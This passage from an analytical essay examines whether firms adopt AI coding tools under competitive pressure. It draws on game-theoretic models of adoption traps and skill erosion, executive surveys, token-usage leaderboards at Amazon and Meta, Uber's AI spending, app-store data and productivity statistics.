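When only a few workers have access to the technology, the manager can threaten to replace anyone whose work fails, so they test it. When nearly everyone has access, the workers know that replacing them all would be too expensive, so they skip the test, collect the higher pay, and face a 10% chance that everybody's work fails at once. Even workers who find out that the technology is flawed may keep using it. Tenev's main example is a formula for pricing mortgage securities that banks kept using before the 2008 financial crisis, although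 many of their own specialists were dissatisfied with it.

Tenev suggests linking pay more closely to results. A manager could also announce an order, such as seniority, for replacing people after a shared failure. The most senior person then has a reason to test, because the manager can always replace one person. Once that person tests, the next most senior would be the first replaced and so has the same reason to test, and so on down the list.

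Tenev applies the model to generative AI but acknowledges this is more speculative. The bad technology in the model causes an obvious failure that the manager eventually sees. A coding tool that merely saves no time may never cause one, so a manager would have even less evidence to act on. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, makes a related argument without data. Each person who accepts AI output unchecked may be choosing sensibly, but together they lower the standards that everyone relies on. Hila thinks institutions can prevent this by setting rules for checking.

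### Why firms may not be able to go back

A firm that discovers its mistake may still find it expensive to stop, especially if its developers have lost skills in the meantime.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a group of people who work either with AI or with their own skill, and who tend to copy colleagues who do better. A person's skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 when they rely on AI. Work done without AI has a value equal to the person's skill, and in the basic model, work done with AI has a fixed value, b.

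A group of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, when AI beats expert work. A group that already relies on AI stops using it only if b falls below about 0.32, with Lambiotte's standard settings. Anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and does badly for a while, so colleagues have little reason to follow. This lower threshold rises to about 0.49 if people relearn their skills twice as fast, but it doesn't depend on how fast they lost them.

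As a result, a temporary discount can have a permanent effect. Suppose an expert's work is worth 1 without AI, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.9 at the normal price and 1.1 during a discount. Experts adopt AI during the discount, and if it lasts long enough for their skills to fade, they keep using AI after the price goes back up. Their work is then worth 0.9 instead of 1. The people in Lambiotte's model don't look ahead, but a company that foresaw this could have some of its developers keep practicing without AI.

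*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper, presents a model in which competition speeds up the loss of skill. Workers in the model receive their output minus a penalty for falling below the average. If the penalty equals the shortfall, someone who produces 90 when the average is 100 receives 80. Each worker who uses more AI raises the average a little, which pushes the others to use more, and they all end up using more than would be best for them as a group. When the AI makes a mistake, they may respond by using even more of it, because meeting today's target matters more to them than recovering their skills.

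Lambiotte's basic model assumes that AI-assisted work doesn't depend on skill, while Meng's assumes that a person with no skill produces nothing even with AI. Research on skills can't yet show which assumption is more accurate, because trials such as Shen and Tamkin's didn't follow developers over the years that these models describe.

### When the trap fails

Fairly small changes to the numbers in the invoicing game would remove the trap. One is growth in demand. If the price were €(112 − Q) instead of €(100 − Q), each firm would earn 576 whether neither or both had the tool. With any stronger demand, both would gain if both adopted, because each would spread the cost of the tool over more customers. In the market worth 100, each firm would likewise keep more than the 50 it had before if the tool attracted enough new business to raise the market's total above 112.

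The trap is also weaker when products differ, because a firm that cuts its costs takes fewer customers from its rival and keeps more of the saving. Suppose one invoicing program is for builders and the other for dentists, so that each firm's sales lower the other's price only half as much as they lower its own. Each firm would then earn 576 if neither adopted and 597 if both did, so what is best for each firm no longer conflicts with what is best for both. Buccella, Fanti and Gori, in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, reach the same conclusion about research that cuts costs.

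One firm may also be better than its rival at using the tool. If only the first invoicing company has enough reviewers to turn extra code into lower costs, it adopts the tool and earns 476, while its rival would gain nothing by buying it. The first company's advantage lasts until its rival learns to review code equally well.

Finally, the tool may be cheap enough to pay for itself. Both invoicing companies gain if it costs less than €84,000 a year, the amount it adds to each firm's profit when both have it. If several sellers offer equally good tools, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price may well fall below that level. If one firm then spends the difference on more tools than its rival has, the two are competing over tools again.

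## Evidence that firms adopt under pressure

A firm that buys a coding tool because its rivals have it may still be glad the tool exists. To show that the firm is in an adoption trap, a researcher would need to find that it wants to keep the tool as long as its rivals have it, but would prefer that no firm had it. In the invoicing game, each company would pay up to €60,000 a year to keep the tool while its rival uses it, and up to €16,000 a year for both to lose it.

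Surveys and news reports can show that managers fear falling behind, but they almost never include whether those managers would rather nobody had AI coding tools.

### Measuring a trap directly

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report a social media experiment with American college students, with real money at stake. They first asked students for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59. They then asked about a deactivation in which the other students would also take part, and TikTok users would pay an average of $28 to make that happen. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

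From the first question alone, the researchers would have concluded that four weeks of TikTok were worth $59 to each user. The answers to the second show that users would be better off if nobody had it. Being on TikTok with everyone else is worth $59 more to a student than being the only one to leave, but $28 less than a month in which everyone leaves. Other people's use therefore costs a student who stays off the platform $87, which keeps people on it.

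Some of the same economists have since tested part of this idea on AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured how much parents would pay for their teenagers to have unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork. Parents would pay more when a larger share of other teenagers used the tools, and this social influence raised the amount by more than 60%. Information about possible harm to learning lowered parents' opinion of the tools and increased their support for banning AI in schools, but it did not reduce what they would pay.

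A parent who buys the tool but supports a ban is in much the same position as the invoicing company. The evidence is weaker than in the TikTok study because parents give up nothing by supporting a ban. When other families pay more, some parents may also do so simply because they take it as a sign that the tools work.

Nobody appears to have run either experiment on coding tools, with firms or developers. Running one on firms with real stakes would be hard because competitors would have to give up the tool together. A researcher could still ask managers hypothetical questions, but a manager who overrates the tool would also overstate what her firm would lose without it.

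### What chief executives say

In its January 2026 survey, the consultancy Boston Consulting Group questioned 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. The chief executives chose the statement that best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. BCG (2026) published the shares who chose "Confident that AI will pay off" and "Pressured to act or risk falling behind".

| Chief executives in | Confident | Pressured |
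|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

BCG interprets its survey to mean that executives in Asia act because they see the value of AI, while those in the West feel pressure. But even in Britain, more chief executives were confident than pressured, and 30% chose neither answer. The British sample is also small, at about 200 executives. If chief executives made up the same share of it as of the whole survey, about 54 answered this question. The 26% who felt pressure would then be 14 people, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

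The question also can't show whether firms are in a trap, because respondents could choose only one answer. A manager in a trap would be right to feel confident that the tool pays off, since her firm earns more with it than it would as the only firm without it. She would also be right to feel pressured, so her choice between the two statements would depend more on her mood than on market conditions.

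BCG's most quoted figure is that 94% of companies will keep investing even if AI does not pay off in 2026. BCG asked respondents what their organisation would do if its AI investments missed their financial targets over the next 12 months, and only 6% chose to pull back. Most of the rest chose to stay the course while making strategic changes, which could include dropping half the projects. A year is also a short time to judge a large investment, so a patient firm under no pressure might give the same answer.

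Another BCG result is closer to the motive Alchian described, in which managers follow accepted practice to protect themselves. Half the chief executives believed that their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. BCG's press release reported this as half believing that their jobs were on the line "if AI does not pay off". The original question is broader, because a board might also dismiss a chief executive for investing too little. A board can exert that pressure even if the company's competitors ignore AI.

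A widely cited figure on adoption under pressure comes from IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025). IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The statement isn't limited to AI, and a chief executive could agree with it after a single rushed purchase.

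The same executives reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the last few years, yet 85% expected their investments in AI for efficiency to pay off by 2027. They may have chosen to take a risk by investing early in something they believed would work, rather than being forced to invest. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

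Surveys of Indian chief executives show how much a question's wording matters. In BCG's survey, 3% chose the statement about pressure. In IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*, 69% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment before the value is clear. The surveys reached different people almost a year apart, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much. It is much easier to agree that fear plays some part in some decisions than to choose it as the best description of your feelings.

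Cisco, which makes networking equipment, surveyed 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries for *How CEOs see AI in 2026*. Of these, 65% feared that their business was missing out on opportunities because it invested too little, and 60% said AI had beaten their expectations in 2025. The fear of missing opportunities need not be a fear of losing customers to rivals, since an executive who has seen AI do better than she expected may reasonably think she should have bought more of it.

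All three sponsors sell AI services or equipment, so they gain if executives believe waiting is dangerous. In the foreword to IBM's study, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders not using AI were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". Cisco listed upgrading infrastructure as chief executives' first priority. Surveys like these may spread the fear of falling behind that they measure. None of the three surveys had questions specifically about coding tools, and BCG's definition of AI investment includes data systems, training and outside partners.

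### Mandates and leaderboards

Some employers require their staff to use AI. In an April 2025 memo, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that the company would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason not to.

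An employer that mandates AI use wants more of it than its employees would choose, but the mandate doesn't prove that competitors forced the decision, because a manager convinced that the tools work would give the same order. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. If developers need practice before a tool helps them, a temporary push could benefit everyone involved.

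Other companies have ranked their staff by how much they use AI. They usually count *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes and that the provider charges for. *Tokenmaxxing* is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, on the assumption that more use means more value. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by tokens. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 24 million per worker per day. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. He told Forbes that there should be no limit.

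Amazon's equivalent was KiroRank, which scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Amazon also had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Some employees had agents do pointless tasks to climb the rankings, and Amazon had to pay for the computing, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it.

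Employees had different reasons for inflating their token counts on the leaderboard. Amazon had told them that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Another said that doing so was "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. Amazon replied that employees had created the leaderboard, KiroRank, as a beta project, that it did not require teams to use AI, and that it monitored tokens only to understand costs and efficiency.

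Roytburg reports similar behaviour at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but these companies have invested heavily in the technology they want their staff to use. In one quarter, the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic accounted for nearly half of Amazon's profit. Such firms have reasons to promote AI that an invoicing company doesn't, so their leaderboards are poor evidence of how competition affects ordinary buyers of coding tools.

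### Why usage is a poor measure once it is a target

Economists call the problem *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Suppose developers at the invoicing company use about two million tokens for every hour that AI saves them. Their manager can then reasonably estimate that someone who used 20 million tokens saved about ten hours. After the manager publishes a ranking of token use, a developer who has saved two hours with four million tokens leaves an agent running overnight to rewrite tests that already worked, using another 30 million. The manager would now estimate that she saved 17 hours, although she still saved only two and the company pays for all 34 million tokens.

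The ranking also makes usage unreliable as evidence of what developers want. Heavy use had suggested that they found the tool helpful, but now it could reflect enthusiasm, fear or boredom. Outsiders who hear that most of a company's developers use AI every week can't tell why, and may buy the tool because they take the figure as a sign that it works.

Amazon still defends measures such as token use and the number of code changes. On 27 October 2026 it published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), which revises the description of its software engineers' role and stresses outcomes over the choice of tools. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" but argues that they have correlated well with the results that matter, and that engineers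 may reasonably use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. The memo doesn't say whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

The correlation only weakly supports the policy, because teams that adopted AI early may already have been stronger. The memo also reports that people who are not adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" are falling behind. This is partly circular, because people with low output metrics are by definition behind on output. Delivery is a better test than token use, but it has the same problem if Amazon measures it by counting changes.

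Other parts of the memo are more careful. It says managers should look at the teams that use AI least, to find out why it isn't working for them, and at the heaviest users, to check that they deliver correspondingly more. Engineers who find that the tools don't help should write down why and tell their manager, which the memo describes as good judgement. Amazon has also replaced raw token totals with a count of engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. That count would be harder to inflate with an idle agent, though someone still has to decide which code is useful.

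### Uber's AI budget

Uber has described its spending on coding tools in more detail than most companies have. To encourage employees to use the tools, it ranked teams by total use on an internal leaderboard. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. If Uber had planned to spend the money evenly over twelve months, it was spending at about three times the planned rate.

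Three accounts differ on what Uber's budget covered, and none gives the amount. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, says it was for AI coding tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*, says it was for Claude Code alone. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, at one point calls it the IT budget, which is hard to believe because the company spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter.

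In May, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not yet connect the growing use of Claude Code with better products for customers. He said Uber might be shipping more, but he found it very hard to conclude from usage figures that it was producing, say, 25% more useful features. That made the spending harder to justify, he said. The chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was more positive on an earnings call the same month, saying that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code and that AI tools were giving employees "superpowers".

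Uber's overspending is weaker evidence of waste than it sounds. Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. A company can exceed a budget based on a bad forecast and still get its money's worth. Macdonald's remarks are stronger evidence because they concern results, and they fit Chen and Stratton's finding that much of the extra code never becomes finished work.

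Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2 June 2026). That allows $18,000 a year for one tool, or $36,000 for an engineer who uses two. The cap stops extreme use but hardly suggests that Uber had lost interest. In August, Naga said that the era of tokenmaxxing was coming to an end, and Uber began asking for clearer evidence of value from its AI spending.

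On 27 August, Uber published an account of how it had controlled the cost. Between February and August, the number of employees using its agents weekly grew sevenfold and their weekly requests to AI models grew 9.4-fold, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. With the same model throughout, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost of a session had fallen by 52% since June. Agents accounted for more than 70% of pull requests, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Khosrowshahi's 10%, which covered only autonomous agents and measured code rather than pull requests.

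According to Mills, Uber saved money partly by sending small tasks to cheaper models, capping sessions at 400,000 tokens and showing engineers the running cost as they worked. Uber stored each session's context for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often paused for more than five minutes and the company then paid to process the same material again. Naga also attributed some of the savings to experiments with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

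With spending flat, a 34% fall in the cost per request allows about 50% more requests. Most of the ninefold growth must therefore have come before April, while spending was still rising, or from a move to cheaper models and simpler tasks. Uber reports how many more requests it gets for its money, but not how many more useful features, which is what Macdonald had asked.

Uber's actions are consistent with a trap, but also with simpler explanations. Its managers may believe that the benefits will come later, or they may have decided that the tools are worth $1,500 a month but not more. In the remarks Angelo reports, Macdonald weighed the spending against what customers received and did not mention competitors. The case is therefore evidence that a firm may struggle to turn code into value, but it gives little evidence of whether Uber would like its rivals to lose the tools too.

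Other companies also cut back in 2026. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T limited staff use, and Stanciuc reports that Atlassian gave its engineers AI budgets. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot, which it owns. These changes are evidence against the idea that competition leaves firms no choice about how much to spend. They are weaker evidence about whether firms could do without the tools, since none of these companies stopped using AI for coding.

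### Pressure on developers, and what they want

Pressure on a company may also lead its developers to work longer hours. Multitudes measured an increase in commits outside normal hours, which is consistent with this, but the measurement can't show why people worked late.

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) suggests that the pressure need not come from the employer. Ranganathan and Ye followed a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. AI made tasks easy to start, so people sent prompts during lunch or in meetings. As employees saw what their colleagues were producing, expectations of speed rose.

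Rising expectations could trap colleagues into working more to keep up, with nobody getting ahead. Ranganathan and Ye studied one company with no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes there. They also didn't ask whether employees would have preferred that nobody had the tools.

Many developers do want AI coding tools. METR had trouble finding people willing to do half their work without AI, and engineers who use AI privately at firms that haven't bought it aren't responding to a mandate.

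People can want to keep a tool even if they would be better off if nobody used it. TikTok users wanted $59 to give up the platform but would have paid for everyone to leave it. A developer might likewise refuse to work without AI only because colleagues who used it would outpace her.

That explanation doesn't fit METR's participants well, though. They worked on their own projects for hourly pay, so they lost little by being slower than somebody else. Those who held back tasks probably liked the tool for what it did. Their employers could still be trapped, because a tool that developers enjoy may cost each firm more than the share of the benefit it can keep.

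## Whether the gains show up in usage, profits and national statistics

A firm may keep little of the benefit from its coding tools because it passes the gains on to customers or employees, or because the gains are small. To find out which, researchers have looked at how much people use new software, what companies earn and pay, and how fast economies grow. These measures are closer to what people care about than commit counts are, but many things besides coding tools affect them.

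### New apps and their users

App stores record when each program first appeared and roughly how many people use it. Demirer and colleagues, who found that agents increased commits on GitHub much more than releases, also collected monthly records from four of these stores. The oldest, SourceForge, mostly offers desktop software.

| Store | New programs a month, before | New programs a month, 2026 | Share with almost no users after three months |
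|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | rose from 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge | | no acceleration | not measured |

"Almost no users" means fewer than ten ratings on Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads, and fewer than ten downloads on Chrome's. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose sharply during 2025, which fits the timing of coding agents better than the growth on the other two stores does. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling since 2020, when it was above 120,000 a month, so the recent rise is only a partial recovery. Growth in Chrome add-ons began in 2024, before agents were available.

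Demirer and colleagues then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. The totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 on Apple's and Google's stores, and they kept falling on Chrome's store, as they had before coding agents appeared. The average new program therefore has fewer users than it used to.

The extra programs may be worse. Agents make it easy to write and publish an app, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and find out what people want, and many may skip that work. If so, there is little business stealing, because an app nobody opens takes no customers from other apps. The loss is the time and money developers spent on it.

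The programs may instead be as good as before, but people can't find them. Space in search rankings and recommendations doesn't grow with the number of apps, and neither does users' attention, so a new app that attracts a user probably takes her from another new app. But if people just need more than three months to discover good apps, total use will rise later, and the extra apps need not take users from one another. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

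Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps can't have helped people find programs that suit them better, because a growing share of apps fails to reach even a small audience. But the number of apps that reach a small audience can rise even as the share falls. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number reaching ten ratings would still have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. With total use flat, that could mean that people found apps that suit them better, that new apps took users from existing ones, or some of both. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Amazon, where new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but readers still gained from the wider choice.

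The records cover barely a year of agent use and count only new programs, not improvements to existing ones. The invoicing company's date fix would not appear in them, nor would most of the software that businesses buy or write for themselves.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using central banks' regular panels and, in Australia, a university's panel. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average reported gain in sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years.

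That average is approximate because executives chose between broad ranges. The researchers counted any gain of up to 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. A gain from coding tools could also be too small for an executive to notice. Cui and colleagues found a 26% gain in pull requests. If developers made up 3% of a company's staff and each produced 26% more, the company's output would rise by less than 1%, even if the extra code were as valuable as the old. In Britain, executives in information and communications, the sector that includes software firms, reported a gain of 0.8%, well above the average but still small.

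The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% fall in employment. Their forecasts of their own firms' sales and hiring have been fairly accurate, but those forecasts covered one year of ordinary business, not the effect of a new technology.

In another survey, executives reported a larger productivity gain from AI than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives in the United States over the same winter. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. They also separately estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment. For example, a firm whose revenue rose by 1% and whose staff fell by 0.5% because of AI would have gained about 1.5%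 in revenue per worker. Calculated this way, the average gain was only 0.6%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference between reported and calculated gains is mostly delay, because better quality and faster work take time to bring in revenue. They point out that the same executives expected a calculated gain of 1.8% in 2026, which matches the gain they had reported for 2025. But this is a forecast by people whose reported gains may already be too high. METR's developers overestimated what AI had done for them, and managers who rely on such developers' accounts could easily make the same mistake. A third possibility is that the gain was real but competition had already lowered prices, so it never showed up in revenue.

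The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) reported similar results in January 2026 from a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Of these, 12% said that AI had both lowered their costs and raised their revenue. According to TechSpot, 56% had seen neither benefit and 22% said AI had increased their costs. However, only 19% of chief executives said they were applying AI to a large extent to their products and services.

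Most of these answers date from the weeks around the release of the models that made agents much more capable. They cover all kinds of AI in all kinds of companies, so they are weak evidence of how software firms fared with coding agents in 2026.

### Pay and employment records

Government and payroll records avoid the problem of self-reports. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records, then compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who had taken up chatbots and for those who had not.

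A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no detectable change in pay or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2% after two years. The estimates were also about zero for heavy users, early adopters and people who said that AI had helped them a lot. Adopters did change occupations and tasks more often, which may explain the title of a March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

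This is good evidence that chatbots had not yet changed what Danish workers earned. It is weaker evidence about productivity, since an employer can keep a gain or pass it on to customers without raising pay. The surveys also ended before agents became common.

Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that used American data from the payroll company ADP. It estimated that generative AI had cut the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Because the estimate is relative, part of it could come from job growth elsewhere. Chen and Stratton found no detectable fall in total employment at firms that adopted coding agents, but such firms could still be hiring fewer beginners and keeping more experienced staff. An employer may also stop hiring beginners because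 it expects AI to do their work, even if AI can't yet do it.

### Why profits are a poor test

A useful tool need not raise profits. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) explained why in *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus*, using data on computer spending at 370 large American firms. Firms that used more computers produced more, and consumers benefited substantially, but Hitt and Brynjolfsson found no evidence that computers had made firms unusually profitable.

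These results are consistent because every firm could buy the same computers at the same price, so competition led them to pass much of the saving on to customers, as in the invoicing game. The firms in Hitt and Brynjolfsson's sample might have lost money without computers, but comparing profits among firms that all had them could not show this.

Revenue per employee can mislead in the same way. Suppose ten people at the invoicing company serve 10,000 customers who each pay €100, so revenue is €100,000 per employee. With AI, the same ten people serve 11,000 customers, but competition lowers the price to €91. Revenue per employee is still about €100,000, although each person now serves 10% more customers. An executive looking only at revenue would honestly report that AI had made no difference.

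Profits can also rise when nobody produces anything more useful, as they did for the first firm to buy the sales tool in the market of fixed size. A study comparing early adopters with their competitors in such a market would find a large return, but it would be a mistake to add up these returns across the industry.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated what customers gain from chatbots such as ChatGPT, though not from coding tools or the software people make with them. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They calculated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025.

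By comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14 billion in 2025. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the benefit goes to users, not to the companies selling the tools. The researchers compare this with the economist William Nordhaus's earlier finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the total gains from major technologies in the second half of the twentieth century.

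A minority of users account for most of the $172 billion. The median user wanted about $11 to give up AI, and if everyone had wanted that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion. The offers were hypothetical, and each person imagined giving up AI alone, as in the TikTok researchers' first question. The answers therefore can't show whether users would be better off if everyone gave it up together. For example, a student who needs a chatbot to keep up with her classmates would count as benefiting from it.

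### AI labs as a test case

If coding tools speed up any business, they should speed up the companies that make them. Their engineers have the newest models and use them heavily, and the companies constantly measure how good their products are.

In October 2026, Google's AI lab, DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of model capabilities rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

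One would expect a steady trend if code were not the main thing holding the lab back. But AI may still have helped, since progress might have slowed without it if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may both be right, for example if AI helped mostly after the period the October report covered, or with work other than code. Still, a lab's leaders have an interest in praising its models, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

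METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, which suggests a larger effect. The effect may differ between the two companies, or the assessments may have measured progress differently. If every lab improved its models twice as fast, none would pull ahead, but their customers would get better models sooner.

### Putting a value on AI-written code

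Another approach is to estimate how much extra code AI has produced and multiply it by what code costs. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) first trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code). They took functions that people had written before AI tools existed, had one language model describe each in English, and had another write a new function from the description. The program learned to tell the human and AI versions apart.

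Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined millions of changes on GitHub between 2019 and 2024, comparing each developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. In the published version of their study, they estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised output by 3.6%. Experienced developers gained, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. Cui and colleagues had found a larger gain among junior developers at Microsoft, though that difference could have been due to chance.

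The 2025 preprint used an estimate that American employers spend $400 billion to $600 billion a year on wages for programming. It estimated a 2.4% increase in output, worth $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. The published estimate of 3.6% would be worth $14.4 billion to $21.6 billion on the same wage bill. Using the larger gains from randomised trials, the preprint calculated a value of $64 billion to $96 billion a year.

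All of these figures assume that code keeps its value as more of it is written. The studies of GitHub and of 718 companies give reason to doubt this, since finished work rose only about a third as much as pull requests. If only a third of the extra code were as valuable as the old, the 3.6% increase would be worth about $5 billion to $7 billion. The figures could also be too low, because wages measure what an employer pays for code, and a program that a million people use may be worth far more than that.

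The calculation also assumes that Python projects on GitHub are typical of all programming, including companies' private code. The comparison can't fully establish that AI caused the extra output, because developers may use AI more in quarters when they have more to do. The data end in 2024, before agents, so the current value is probably higher than the preprint's lower range.

### Productivity statistics

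The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) reports that productivity, measured as output per hour worked, rose by 12.9% in software publishing in 2025. This was the fastest growth among the ten largest service industries that BLS covered in its August release.

| Year | Growth in output per hour, software publishers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7% |
| 2022 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6.9% |
| 2024 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12.9% |

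The jump came in the year coding agents arrived, but it is too early to credit them because the figures in BLS's *Labor Productivity for Information* (2026) may still change a great deal. In June 2026 the matching BLS series showed growth of only 0.5% for 2023, which suggests that the 6.9% figure is the result of a large revision.

Software output also depends heavily on sales, because copies cost almost nothing to make. If the invoicing company sells 20% more subscriptions with the same staff, its output per hour rises by about 20%, even if its developers work as before. Many software publishers were selling new AI features in 2025, and laying off marketing staff also raises output per hour. The industry figure combines these effects with any effect of coding tools. It also leaves out the many developers who work for banks, shops and manufacturers.

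Figures for the whole economy measure the effects of coding tools even less directly. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% in the quarter itself. That was the fastest growth since 2020. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

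The effect of coding tools would be hard to find in national productivity statistics even if it were large. The highest estimate in Daniotti and colleagues' preprint, $96 billion, is about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year. The BLS estimate of productivity growth over the past year, first published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, changed by about 0.3 percentage points within a month. The gain from coding tools would also have built up over several years, so one year's growth would include only part of it.

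Some of any productivity gain would not count as output at first. Nobody sells the software that companies write for themselves, so national accountants value it largely by what it cost to make, mainly developers' pay. If a bank's developers produce twice as much useful internal software for the same salaries, measured output may hardly change until the software helps the bank serve its customers.

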